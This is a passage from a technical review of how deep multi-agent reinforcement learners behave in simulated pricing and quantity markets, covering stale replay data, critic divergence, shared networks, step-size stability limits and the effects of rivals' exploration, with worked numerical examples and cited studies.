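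In this market, stale data delayed convergence, but very small buffers made the outcome unstable. With 129 or 256 rounds, prices fell to cost quickly but did not always stay there, probably because the buffer no longer held rounds that showed the loss from moving away.

Old data can even bring prices closer to the one-round Nash equilibrium. In *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay*, Han (2021) trained pairs of deep Q-learners that could see past prices. Prices ended very close to that equilibrium when the learners trained on random draws from the replay buffer, and higher when they trained on the latest rounds. Han suggests that random draws break up the sequences of moves and replies through which the firms would otherwise coordinate.

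*When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that if the buffer is larger than the whole run, the learner samples old rounds far more often than new ones. For example, in a run of 18,000 rounds, a program that draws a random batch of 128 after every fourth round would sample a round from a tenth of the way through the run about 74 times on average, and one from nine-tenths of the way through about three times.

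### Correcting old experience for changed opponents

Some early researchers in multi-agent deep learning switched off replay or kept only recent rounds, according to *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues proposed two corrections that keep the old data.

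Their first method weights each stored round by the probability of the other agents' actions now, divided by their probability when the round was played. Suppose the rival coffee firm used to charge 5.5 in 90 per cent of rounds and 4 in the rest, and now does the reverse. A stored round in which it charged 5.5 gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and one in which it charged 4 gets a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The weighted average is correct, but a few rounds dominate it, which makes training noisy. The method also requires the rival's probabilities, which a researcher can read from a simulation but a real firm could not normally know.

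The second method adds a "fingerprint" to each stored round: the training iteration and the exploration rate at the time. The network can then learn different values for different stages of training. A firm does not need to know its rival's policy to use this method, but it would have to know or guess the rival's exploration rate if that differed from its own.

Foerster and colleagues tested both methods in the video game StarCraft, with teams of three or five soldiers that learned separately but shared a reward. Networks without memory improved slightly with the weights and greatly with fingerprints. Networks with memory gained less, because they could often infer the stage of training from how randomly their teammates behaved. Although stale data hurt learning in these tests, ordinary replay with no correction still did better than no replay in every case.

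Fingerprints remain a standard remedy, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends them. More recent methods change which rounds the learner samples. Prioritised replay, a common approach, favours rounds with large TD errors, but after a rival changes its price, the outdated rounds may have the largest errors. *GB-DQN* (2025) therefore combines this priority with a preference for recent rounds. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports an 11.5 per cent improvement over the best earlier replay methods on four simulated control tasks whose conditions changed. Both papers deal with a single learner whose actions do not affect how conditions change, whereas a rival firm responds to what the learner does.

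### Predictions trained on other predictions

If a firm's price today affects what its rival does tomorrow, the critic has to predict later profits as well. The program then trains it towards this target:

target = profit this round + discount × critic's prediction for the next round

Training one prediction on another is called bootstrapping, and table-based Q-learning does it too. Suppose a coffee firm earns 18 every round and the discount is 0.95. The correct value is 18/(1 − 0.95) = 360, of which only 18 comes from the profit just observed. If the prediction for the next round is too high by 20, the target is too high by 19. In a table, the error shrinks by 5 per cent with each pass and eventually disappears.

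In a network, an error in the critic's estimates can grow. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, points out that changing even one parameter of a network changes its estimates for all combinations of prices. The critic therefore produces estimates for prices that the firm has never charged, with little to keep them accurate. Since the actor moves towards the prices with the highest estimated values, it tends to find prices whose values are overestimated. If it finds a price whose estimated value is too high by 25, the next target is too high by 0.95 × 25 = 23.75, which is more than the original error of 20.

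*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) describes this feedback loop for methods like DDPG and reports clear overestimation in simulated robots. Experience normally limits the overestimation, because a learner that tries an overrated action soon observes its real reward. But a few new observations have little effect on training when the buffer is large, and *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) notes that training too often on old data tends to make critics diverge.

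*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) tested whether divergence begins with untried actions. Forcing the actor to stay close to actions already in the buffer greatly reduced the critic's divergence but did not eliminate it. All three papers study single agents, so a critic can diverge even when no rival is learning.

### Two DDPG firms that change prices at random times

Murthy and Pandey (2026), in *Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing*, report what may be critic divergence in a pricing market. Each buyer chooses one of two firms or buys nothing. The share of buyers who choose firm *i* follows a logit formula:

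q_i = exp(4(1 − p_i)) / [1 + exp(4(1 − p_i)) + exp(4(1 − p_j))]

Production costs nothing, and the firms can charge anything from 0 to 2. The Nash price is 0.473 and the joint-monopoly price is 0.925.

In the baseline, both firms change their prices together every 0.5 time units. In the other conditions, each firm changes its price at random moments and may see its rival's price only after a delay. A firm's reward is the profit it earns until its next price change. Each run had 300 episodes of 60 time units, and Murthy and Pandey ran each condition with five random seeds. They averaged prices over the last 40 episodes and converted them into a collusion index:

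index = (average price − 0.473) / (0.925 − 0.473)

The index is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Price changes | Delay in seeing rival's price | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, every 0.5 time units | None | 0.785 | 0.69 ± 0.11 |
| Random, 1 per time unit | None | 0.635 | 0.36 ± 0.08 |
| Random, 1 per time unit | 0.5 | 0.619 | 0.32 ± 0.09 |
| Random, 1 per time unit | 1 | 0.599 | 0.28 ± 0.09 |
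| Random, 1 per time unit | 2 | 0.609 | 0.30 ± 0.10 |
| Random, 0.5 per time unit | 1 | 0.625 | 0.34 ± 0.09 |
| Random, 1 per time unit, with a temporary fall in demand | 1 | 0.625 | 0.34 ± 0.07 |
| Random, 5 per time unit | 1 | about 0.94 | 1.03 ± 0.95 |

Random timing alone reduced the index by 48 per cent, from 0.69 to 0.36. The baseline firms also changed their prices twice as often, which could explain part of the difference. In a further grid of conditions, with three seeds each, Murthy and Pandey had some firms make two random changes per time unit, the baseline's average frequency. With no delay, these firms' index was 0.40, so the timing seems to account for most of the fall.

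The evidence on delay is weaker. A delay of 1 lowered the index from 0.36 to 0.28, a drop about as large as the variation between seeds, and the paper tests each condition only against the baseline. In the grid, for firms with two changes per time unit, the index fell steadily from 0.40 to 0.21 as the delay rose from 0 to 2. For firms with one change every two time units, the index showed no trend.

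The index measures how high prices are but not why. When both firms charge 0.785, either could cut its price to 0.61 and raise its immediate profit by about 10 per cent. They may have learned to punish such cuts, or they may have failed to discover the gain. Murthy and Pandey interpret the high, steady prices as tacit collusion, but they do not report a test in which one firm cuts its price and the other responds.

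In one condition, demand at any given prices fell by 60 per cent for ten time units. Prices fell and stayed lower for the rest of the episode. The firms earned 7.5 per cent less than without the shock. At unchanged prices, the lost demand would have reduced their earnings by about 10 per cent, so the result does not show that the lasting price cut hurt them.

### What went wrong at five price changes per time unit

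Three of the five runs with the fastest price changes ended with an index of about 0.35, similar to the slower runs. In the other two, prices rose above the monopoly level and the index exceeded 1.9. The reported averages imply a price of about 1.4 in those two runs. If both firms charge 1.4, each earns less than at the Nash equilibrium, and either could more than double its profit by cutting its price to about 0.77. The high prices therefore resulted from a failure to learn rather than successful collusion.

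Murthy and Pandey call the failure critic divergence, although they report only the prices and not the critic's predictions. They suggest that rapid feedback made the critic unstable before the buffer held enough variety. No further experiment isolates that cause, and going from one price change per time unit to five altered several things at once:

- Each firm made about 90,000 pricing decisions instead of 18,000, and its networks went through about five times as many updates. The buffer held 50,000 decisions, so it filled up only in the fast runs.
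- Exploration noise shrank with every decision and reached its minimum after about 11,500. That took around 190 of the 300 episodes at the slower rate but only 38 at the faster one. By the end of a fast run, the buffer held only rounds with very little exploration.
- Less time passed between decisions, so the discount per decision rose from about 0.95 to 0.99. In a steady market, the critic's own prediction would then make up 99 per cent of its training target instead of 95 per cent.

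The second and third changes fit the theory that critics diverge because they overestimate the value of prices the firm rarely tries. Stale data is a less likely cause, because the slower firms stored data from every round since the start of training and their runs were stable.

The sample is also very small, and two failures in five runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent. Murthy and Pandey tested three other delays at the same fast rate of price changes and classed all the results as stable, so frequent price changes do not reliably cause the failure. They did not train a single DDPG firm at this rate against a rival with a fixed price, so it is unclear whether the failure requires a second learner.

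### When agents share a network

Some simulations use one network for many agents, which is called parameter sharing. Each agent feeds its own observations into the network, and all the agents' experience trains the same weights. This saves computation, but it also means that each update to the weights changes how all the agents behave.

In the coffee market, two firms with the same network and the same observations would charge the same price, apart from exploration. A critic that receives only the firm's own price would then learn what each firm earns when both charge the same price. Those earnings are highest at the joint-monopoly price, not the Nash price. Separate exploration noise for each firm would partly correct this mistake by making their prices differ in some rounds.

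Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied parameter sharing in a prisoner's dilemma rather than a market. They placed 900 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played the game with its four neighbours. Two agents that cooperate earn 1 each, and two that defect earn 0. If only one defects, it earns 1 + D and the other loses D, where D is a number the researchers varied. All the agents shared one DQN and one replay buffer, and each could see only its own last action and those of its neighbours.

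Cooperation fell when Weng and Lee increased either D or the amount of exploration during training. They measured cooperation after training, with learning switched off and exploration set to the same low level in every case, so the difference came from what the network had learned. The predicted values stayed within bounds, but the gap between the values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero. Outdated experience was probably not the main reason, since the buffer held 90,000 records, which covers only the last 100 rounds for 900 agents.

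To test whether sharing a network caused the decline, Weng and Lee randomly divided the agents into ten groups, each with its own network. Cooperation then partly recovered at high levels of exploration. But the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with, so Weng and Lee set the threshold for collapse at 15 per cent for them and 55 per cent for the fully shared network. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that sharing caused the decline.

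Their other test is more convincing. They added the current exploration level and the stage of training to what each agent observed, much like the fingerprints of Foerster and colleagues. With both signals, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. When they added only the exploration level, cooperation at high exploration was lower than in the original result. The network seems to have needed information about how far its neighbours' learning had progressed.

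For two firms, cooperating in this game would mean keeping prices high, and defecting would mean undercutting. Less cooperation would therefore bring prices closer to the Nash equilibrium and benefit buyers, so a collapse of cooperation does not correspond to a collapse of trade. The result also may not apply to pricing studies that, like Frick's, give each firm its own network. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) likewise gives each seller a separate DQN and replay buffer, so one seller's exploration can affect the other's network only through the market.

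## How the shape of demand affects stability

The demand curve determines how strongly firms affect each other through the market. Starting with a much simpler learner, one without stale data or a faulty critic, helps test whether elastic demand makes simultaneous learning less stable.

In each round, a gradient learner changes its price or output by the true slope of its profit times a fixed step size. The slope is the rate at which profit would change if the learner raised its price or output slightly. If the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.1, a price setter raises its price by 0.2. The actors in DDPG and PPO do roughly the same thing with estimated slopes.

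### Firms that set prices

Suppose that each of two firms has a unit cost of c and sells

q_i = a − b·p_i + d·p_j

In the coffee market, a is 10, b is 2, and d and c are both 1. The slope of firm *i*'s profit with respect to its own price is

g_i = a + bc − 2b·p_i + d·p_j

and the firm moves from p_i to p_i + η·g_i, where η is the step size.

If the rival's price is fixed, the slope equals −2b times the firm's distance from its best response, so each update multiplies that distance by 1 − 2bη. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so a lone learner converges if the step size η is below 1/b. With a larger step size, it overshoots by more than its original error.

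When both firms learn, each firm's error also depends on the other's. Let x_1 and x_2 be the distances of the two prices from the Nash price. After one step, they become

x_1 → (1 − 2bη)·x_1 + dη·x_2

x_2 → (1 − 2bη)·x_2 + dη·x_1

Adding the two lines shows that each update multiplies the sum of the errors by 1 − η(2b − d). Subtracting them shows that it multiplies the gap between the prices by 1 − η(2b + d). The second factor sets the tighter limit on the step size η, so two learners converge only if η is below 2/(2b + d).

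In the coffee market, the step-size limit is 0.5 for a lone learner and 0.4 for two. At a step size of 0.45, each step multiplies the size of a lone learner's error by 0.8, but multiplies the gap between two learners' prices by 1.25. If the two charge 4.1 and 3.9, one step moves their prices to 3.875 and 4.125, widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.25. The first firm's price cut was too large for a rival charging 3.9, and the rival's simultaneous increase made the cut even less suitable.

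The gap can only grow so far, because sales cannot fall below zero. After 14 steps, one firm charges about 6.27 and sells nothing. Its profit no longer responds to small price changes, so it keeps that price for a round while its rival raises its own. Two steps later the gap is back to about 0.71, and it starts growing again. Prices in the market therefore fluctuate within a range instead of diverging as the formula predicts.

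A higher b makes each firm's demand more responsive and lowers both limits, so the claim that elastic demand destabilises price setters is partly true. But this effect also occurs when only one firm is learning. Simultaneous learning only multiplies the limit by 2b/(2b + d), which is 0.8 in the coffee market and cannot fall below two-thirds if a firm's own price affects its sales more than its rival's price does. If b rises while d stays the same, this factor moves closer to 1.

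The cross-price effect therefore determines how much harder a second learner makes the problem. *Polymatrix Competitive Gradient Descent* (Ma, Letcher and colleagues, 2021) describes the general pattern, in which agents that all follow their own gradients at once need smaller steps as their competitive interaction grows stronger.

Elasticity also differs from the slope of demand. If a falls from 10 to 7 in the coffee market, the Nash price falls from 4 to 3 and own-price elasticity at the Nash price rises from 1.33 to 1.5, but neither limit changes. If d rises from 1 to 1.5, total sales respond half as much when both firms raise their prices together, but the limit for two learners falls from 0.4 to 0.36. In this case, the less responsive market is less stable.

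### Firms that set quantities

Now suppose that two firms make an identical product and choose how much to produce. The price is

P = A − B(q_1 + q_2)

where B is the fall in price for each extra unit. A high B means steep, inelastic demand, because the price must fall a long way before buyers take another unit. The slope of firm *i*'s profit with respect to its own output is

A − c − 2B·q_i − B·q_j

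A lone learner converges if its step size η is below 1/B. With two learners, each update multiplies the gap between their outputs by 1 − Bη and the sum of their errors by 1 − 3Bη, so they converge only if η is below 2/(3B). Above that limit, both firms produce too much and then both cut back too far.

Steeper demand lowers this limit, so markets with inelastic demand are less stable when firms set quantities. The same reversal occurs with the coffee firms. If they set quantities, their inverse demand is p_i = 10 − (2/3)q_i − (1/3)q_j, and the same method gives the limits below. "More elastic" means that b and d both double.

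| What the firms choose | Demand | Limit for one learner | Limit for two learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Original | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Prices | More elastic | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Quantities | Original | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Quantities | More elastic | 3 | 2.4 |

More elastic demand halves the limits for price setters and doubles them for quantity setters. This is because, with elastic demand, a small price change has a large effect on sales, but a small change in output has little effect on the price. The limits would move in the same directions for a monopolist. Adding a second learner reduces the limit by a fifth in every row.

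These limits are illustrative and do not carry over directly to deep learners. An actor network often outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the program scales to the allowed price range. If that range is 1 to 10, each unit of output moves the price by 4.5, and the limit of 0.4 becomes 0.4/4.5², or about 0.02. Many deep learners also use an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the slopes. A steeper profit curve then barely changes the step size, which may weaken or remove the effect of elasticity.

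### Three firms that play best responses

In some models, each firm moves straight to its best response to the others' last actions. Suppose that in a linear Cournot market with n firms, every firm's output is above equilibrium by the same amount. Each firm then cuts back, and its next error is −(n − 1)/2 times the last one. This factor is −0.5 for two firms, −1 for three and −1.5 for four.

The demand slope B does not appear in the factor, so the steepness of demand does not change the result. Two firms converge, three oscillate and larger numbers are unstable. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, credit this result to Palander and Theocharis, who found it independently.

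For example, suppose A − c is 12 and B is 1. With three firms, each produces 3 in equilibrium. If all three start at 4, their best responses alternate between 2 and 4 forever. With four firms, each produces 2.4 in equilibrium. If all four start at 2.5, they move to 2.25, then 2.625, and the swings grow until they alternate between producing 6 each and producing nothing.

That last pattern is typical once outputs cannot be negative. Liu and colleagues prove that simultaneous best responses under linear demand always lead to either the Nash equilibrium or a cycle that repeats every two rounds, even if the firms have different costs. The cycles can arise only because the firms all move at once. If the firms took turns, they would reach the equilibrium.

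The failure at three firms also depends on step size. A best response is the same as a gradient step of 1/(2B), and n quantity setters converge only if their steps are smaller than 2/((n + 1)B). With three firms, that limit is 1/(2B), so best responses fail to converge. Three gradient learners with smaller steps would converge in the same market.

For price setters, by contrast, simultaneous best responses in a linear market converge for any number of firms, as long as each firm's own price affects its sales more than all its rivals' prices combined. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) uses a similar condition to prove convergence for sellers that estimate demand from their own price experiments and ignore some of their competitors. The proof also requires any nonlinear demand to be close to linear over the relevant range of prices.

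When firms play best responses, more responsive own demand helps stability. Each round multiplies the coffee firms' errors by at most d/(2b), or 0.25. If b doubles and d stays at 1, this limit falls to 0.125. So even among price setters, a higher b can hurt stability when firms learn with a fixed step and help it when they play best responses.

### Chaos when demand has constant elasticity

Unlike straight-line demand in Liu and colleagues' model, curved demand can produce chaos, even in a very simple market. Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Markets*, study sellers who choose how much to produce when the demand curve is P = 1/X, where X is total output. Buyers always spend a total of 1, so market elasticity is 1 at every price.

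Suppose that n gradient learners have the same unit cost c and start at the same output x. They then stay identical, and each round takes them to

x + η[(n − 1)/(n²x) − c]

In equilibrium, each produces (n − 1)/(n²c). With two firms and a cost of 1, that is 0.25 each, and the price is 2.

Cheung and colleagues prove that this system is chaotic if the step size is at least 3(n − 1)/(n²c²). They use a definition known as Li–Yorke chaos, which has two parts:

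- The system has cycles of every length.
- There are uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other and then separate again.

The proof relies on a 1975 theorem by Li and Yorke, by which a continuous rule that keeps outputs within an interval is chaotic in this sense if it has a cycle of length three. For two firms with a cost of 1, the theorem's threshold is a step of 0.75. The paper's argument that outputs stay within an interval covers steps from 0.75 to just under 1. With a step of 1 or more, an update can take output to zero or below, where the formula no longer makes sense.

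Instability starts before the threshold. With two firms and a cost of 1, the equilibrium is unstable once the step exceeds 0.5. The limit is the same when one firm learns and its rival always produces 0.25, so the second learner does not cause this instability. Simultaneous learning matters more in larger markets. With ten firms all learning, the limit is a fifth of what it would be if only one were learning.

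Li–Yorke chaos guarantees that unpredictable paths exist, but not that most starting points lead to them. For example, at a step of 0.755, two firms that each start at an output of 0.434 end up repeating a cycle of about 0.114, 1.013 and 0.444. Their price goes from 4.38 to 0.49 to 1.13 and back again. These swings are severe, and the price is below cost in one round of three, but they are predictable.

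Cheung and colleagues emphasise that the threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so even small steps cause chaos in markets with many firms. They also show irregular total output in a simulation of 10,000 firms with different costs and a step of 0.0005. But each firm's equilibrium output also shrinks with n, so a step at the threshold is still large relative to the firm's output. At that step size, a firm that produces far too much can cut its output in one round by almost three times its equilibrium output.

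Replacing the demand curve with P = X^(−γ), where market elasticity is 1/γ, allows elasticity to vary. A computer check of when two firms meet the conditions for chaos showed that chaos is more likely when demand is less elastic. This result agrees with the linear case for quantity setters but contradicts the general claim that elastic demand destabilises markets.

A calculation around the equilibrium supports their finding, with one qualification. If two identical firms start at the same output, they converge from nearby only if the step is below

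(market elasticity × total equilibrium output) / c

With a cost of 1, this limit rises with elasticity, from 0.26 at an elasticity of two-thirds to 0.5 at an elasticity of 1 and 1.125 at an elasticity of 2. But changing γ also changes the size of the market, which can reverse the order. With a cost of 5, the limit is 0.02 at an elasticity of 1 and 0.009 at an elasticity of 2, so the more elastic market needs a smaller step. Relative to equilibrium output, the limit always rises with elasticity.

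The shape of the demand curve also matters when firms play best responses. Two firms always converge under linear demand, but under P = 1/X they converge only if neither firm's cost is more than about 5.83 times the other's. Beyond that ratio, their outputs spiral away from equilibrium and end in a cycle.

### A rule that converges

Cheung and colleagues blame the chaos on firms that all try to influence the price at once, and they propose a rule for firms too small to influence it. Under this rule, called proportional response, a firm reinvests its revenue from the last round, up to the limit of its capital, and divides it among products in proportion to what it earned from each. The rule needs no step size, and the firm needs to know only its own revenues. They prove that the rule converges to the competitive equilibrium from any start in which every firm invests something in every product.

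With a single product and ample capital, the rule works almost at once. Suppose two firms with a unit cost of 1 invest 0.3 and 0.1, and buyers spend a total of 1. The firms receive 0.75 and 0.25, invest those amounts in the next round, and receive the same again. Total output is now 1, so the price is 1, equal to unit cost. The Nash price in this market is 2, and either firm could make a profit by producing less.

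The rule is therefore stable at a different price from the one that profit-seeking duopolists should reach. The difference matters less in a large market, where the Nash price is close to cost (1.01 with 100 identical firms). Cheung and colleagues also bound the gain from deviating when capital is scarce. If no firm's capital exceeds 1 per cent of the spending on any product, and returns are well above cost, a firm can raise its profit by only a little more than 1 per cent. In a market with two or three firms, stability under this rule is weak evidence about learners that maximise profit.

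### A convergence proof for policy gradients

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cournot Games* (Shi and Zhang, 2020) proves a much more positive result for firms that set quantities. Each firm draws its output at random around a mean, replaces negative draws with zero, and moves the mean in the direction that raises its expected profit. Methods that adjust action probabilities in this way are called policy gradient methods, and PPO is one of them.

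The firms converge to the unique Nash equilibrium from any starting point if the price is a linear function of total output or there are only two firms. The theorem also requires that the price falls at a constant or increasing rate as output rises, that a firm's marginal cost does not fall as it expands, and that the random draws follow a bell curve or a similar distribution. In the linear case, the proof works for every downward slope, so the elasticity of demand does not affect whether the firms converge.

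Shi and Zhang's convergence proof is compatible with the chaos theorem for two reasons. The demand curve P = 1/X breaks the proof's assumptions, because price falls more and more slowly as output rises. The proof also treats learning as continuous movement along the slope, which corresponds to very small steps. The result cannot hold for every step size, since two gradient learners under linear demand fail to converge once the step exceeds 2/(3B).

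Simulations with estimated slopes agreed with the proof. Three firms facing P = 1 − X converged to outputs of 0.25 each when they had no costs, and to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 when their unit costs were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Two firms also converged with quadratic and cubic price functions, as did three firms with a quadratic price function, a case outside the theorem. Each of these learners adjusts a single number, so the result does not cover the critic errors and replay buffers of deep learners such as DDPG.

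### Closer substitutes

The cross-price effect matters most when products are close substitutes. *A Bertrand duopoly game with differentiated products reconsidered* (Li and Li, 2023) analyses two price-setting gradient learners whose buyers always spend the same total amount, so market elasticity is 1 however similar the products are. As the products become closer substitutes, only the elasticity of each firm's own demand rises.

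Li and Li derive exact stability conditions for two degrees of substitutability. For firms with the same unit cost c and the same step size, their formulas give these values:

| | Weaker substitutes | Closer substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Own-price elasticity at equilibrium | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Market elasticity | 1 | 1 |
| Nash price | 5c | 3c |
| Step limit for one learner | 333c² | 54c² |
| Step limit for two learners | 286c² | 43c² |

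Closer substitutes make the market much less stable. This is the best support for the claim that elastic demand destabilises price setters, because market elasticity stays constant. Li and Li suggest that fiercer competition, or even a price war, may be the reason. However, the limits for a single learner fall by a factor of 6.2, compared with 6.6 for two learners, so nearly all the loss of stability would occur even if the rival never changed its price.

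The result does not hold for all costs. Li and Li give an example in which one firm's cost is about 125 times the other's, and the equilibrium is stable with closer substitutes but unstable with weaker ones. They also point out that earlier studies of Cournot markets reached the opposite conclusion, that more differentiated products cause instability. This is further evidence that results for price setters do not apply to quantity setters.

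### The missing experiment with deep learners

No published experiment seems to vary only the elasticity of demand and test whether deep learners still settle. Most pricing studies use a single demand curve. The price-setting experiments in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) use a logit formula and fix the parameter that governs price sensitivity at 0.25, the same value that Murthy and Pandey use. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares Q-tables, DQN and PPO in one market with a limit on production capacity and one without, but this does not isolate elasticity. In electricity markets, Ma and colleagues found that generators earned similar profits under four gradient methods, including ordinary simultaneous learning, but they report no comparison of more and less elastic demand.

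The closest experiment is in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which compares several deep learners in three types of price competition. When production capacity was limited, all the learners ended with collusive prices. With logit demand, some outcomes were collusive and others competitive. In the standard Bertrand market, most learners colluded or ended with widely dispersed prices. The type of market clearly affects the outcome, but these markets differ in much more than elasticity, and high prices can be stable.

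The effect of elasticity is difficult to isolate in an experiment. When a price setter charges its best-response price, its own-price elasticity equals that price divided by its margin over cost, so making demand more elastic at equilibrium also means changing the price or the cost. If the allowed price range stays the same, a given amount of exploration then becomes larger relative to the margin. An experiment would need to adjust for this, and to train a single learner in each market to separate the effect of elasticity from that of simultaneous learning.

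Hazenberg, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in Supply Chains*, tested deep learners on more realistic demand, but that demand was almost completely inelastic. They trained a prediction model on a British giftware retailer's sales from 2009 to 2011, and the model's price elasticity was only −0.072. At that elasticity, a 10 per cent price rise would reduce sales by about 0.7 per cent and raise revenue by 9.2 per cent. Several of the learners kept raising their prices, which was profitable. Hazenberg and colleagues warn that this might not happen in elastic markets such as travel or groceries, and they recommend testing those next.

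The benchmark therefore cannot show whether elastic demand destabilises learning, although it found large differences between algorithms. Four agents competed over 104 simulated weeks in each of 30 episodes. The benchmark's measure of price volatility was 0.085 for independent deep Q-learners, 0.075 for QMIX, which trains the agents' value networks together, and 0.052 for MADDPG. It was 0.024 for agents that followed fixed pricing rules.

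Even these differences may have little to do with learning. According to the paper, the Q-learners and QMIX began by choosing every price change at random, and the random share was multiplied by 0.995 each episode. If that is accurate, they were still choosing about 86 per cent of their price changes at random in the last episode, so much of the volatility may have come directly from exploration.

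## How one firm's exploration can damage the market for all

A coffee firm that tries an unusual price changes its rival's profit in the same round. The rival sees only its own profit, so it may learn as if market conditions had changed. If the trial prices are high enough, buyers may leave, and then neither firm learns anything useful. "Destructive experimentation" is a convenient name, though not an established technical term, for exploration that cuts other learners' rewards or removes demand, so that they learn the wrong thing or nothing.

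### Noise from rivals' trial prices

Suppose a coffee firm charges 4. It earns 6 if its rival tries a price of 0, 18 if the rival charges 4, and 30 if the rival tries 8. If the rival stays at 4 and the firm moves its own price to 3 or 5, its profit falls by only 2. The rival's trial prices therefore change the firm's profit by 12, which is six times the effect the firm is trying to measure.

If the rival always charged 4, the firm could learn that 4 is better than 5 by trying each price once. Now suppose the rival charges 4 in nine rounds out of ten and otherwise picks a price at random from 0 to 20. The firm's profit averages 19.8 at a price of 4 and 18.4 at a price of 5, with standard deviations of about 7.7 and 10.3. The firm would have to try each price about 335 times before the gap between the averages was twice its standard error.

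The rival's trials raise the firm's average profit, because most of them are high prices that send customers to the firm. But they can also make the firm overestimate the profit from a price. Suppose the firm correctly estimates that charging 5.5 earns 13.5, and tries it in the same round as its rival tries 20. The firm earns 85.5, and with a learning rate of 0.1 its estimate for 5.5 rises to 20.7. That is more than the 18 it expects from charging 4, so it switches to 5.5. It needs about five ordinary rounds at that price to correct the mistake. During those rounds, the rival earns 22.5 instead of 18 by charging 4, which changes the rival's estimates too.

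Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, call this the alter-exploration problem and describe the result as a vicious circle. When an agent explores, it has not changed its policy, but the others may adapt as if it had, and their adaptation then disturbs the first agent.

The problem becomes more frequent as the number of agents grows. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the probability that at least one of them explores in a given round is

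1 − (1 − ε)^n

If ten firms each explore independently 10 per cent of the time, at least one of them explores in 65 per cent of rounds. Each firm has nine rivals, so it faces at least one exploring rival in 61 per cent of rounds.

The harm from one firm's exploration depends on the market. If nine rivals share the cross-price effect that one rival had before, the firm's profit rises by 1.33 instead of 12 when one of them tries a price of 8. But if the cheapest firm serves every buyer, as in the price-only electricity market, a firm that tries a single low price takes all the sales of the other nine.

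The firms could each explore less, but to keep the chance that anyone explores in a given round at 10 per cent, each of the ten would have to explore in only about 1 per cent of rounds. A firm choosing at random among 91 prices would then try any particular price about once in 8,700 rounds, compared with once in 910 if it explored in 10 per cent of rounds. Matignon and colleagues similarly used a low exploration rate, 0.05 per cent per agent, in a simulation with 270 agents.

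### Learning to suit agents that explore

An agent can measure its average rewards perfectly and still learn the wrong action, because the averages include other agents' trials. Matignon and colleagues illustrate this with the climbing game, in which two agents each choose A, B or C and receive the same reward:

| | Other agent plays A | Other agent plays B | Other agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
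| Agent plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both agents to play A. But if the other agent chooses at random, A earns −6.33 on average, B earns −5.67 and C earns 1.67, so both agents learn to play C. Once they explore less, B looks better than C against a partner that plays C, and they can move to B together. They then stay there, because if one agent alone switched to A, the reward would fall from 7 to −30. Ordinary Q-learners reached the best outcome in only 16 per cent of 500 trials, even though Matignon and colleagues had tuned the learners' exploration.

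Reducing exploration over time helps, but the right pace is hard to find. In a related game, two agents earned 10 if they coordinated on one of two good outcomes and lost 100 if each aimed for a different one. When exploration declined fastest, no trials ended at a good outcome. The success rate rose to 97 per cent when exploration declined more slowly, but fell to 73 per cent at the slowest pace.

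Agents may also come to rely on each other's random actions. Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues (2015), in *Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning*, trained a group of agents that each explored 10 per cent of the time, then froze their policies and replaced varying numbers of them with agents that acted at random. The group did best when about 10 per cent of its members acted at random, and worse when none did. HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *CLEANing the Reward*, likewise found that performance dropped as soon as they turned exploration off, and they attributed the drop to what they call exploratory action noise.

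In one set-up used by Colby and colleagues, each of 1,000 agents supplies between 0 and 9 units, and all receive a shared reward that is greatest when they supply 400 units in total. If each agent explores a tenth of the time, about 100 agents choose at random in any round. They supply about 450 units, more than the ideal total, so the other 900 do best to supply nothing. When exploration stops, nobody supplies anything and the reward is zero.

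These experiments all involve teams with a shared reward, and exploration can affect competing firms differently. Suppose both coffee firms explore in a tenth of rounds, charging a random price drawn uniformly from 0 to 20, and each finds its true best response to the other's average behaviour. These random prices average 10, which raises each firm's estimate of what its rival charges. In the other rounds, both firms settle at 4.19. If exploration stops and they stay at that price, buyers are worse off than at the Nash equilibrium, while each firm earns 18.54, slightly more than the 18 it would earn there.

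With exploration in 30 per cent of rounds, the price would be 4.55, more than a third of the way from the Nash price to the joint-monopoly price. An observer might take this for mild collusion, even though neither firm responds to the other's past prices. The result depends on the range of prices the researcher allows. If the trial prices ranged only from 0 to 8, their average would be 4 and the error would disappear.

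### Exploring in private

HolmesParker and colleagues' remedy is a training signal called a CLEAN reward, short for "Coordinated Learning without Exploratory Action Noise". Every agent openly takes the action it currently considers best. It then calculates in private how the reward would have changed if it alone had acted differently:

CLEAN reward = (reward if the agent had taken the alternative) − (actual reward)

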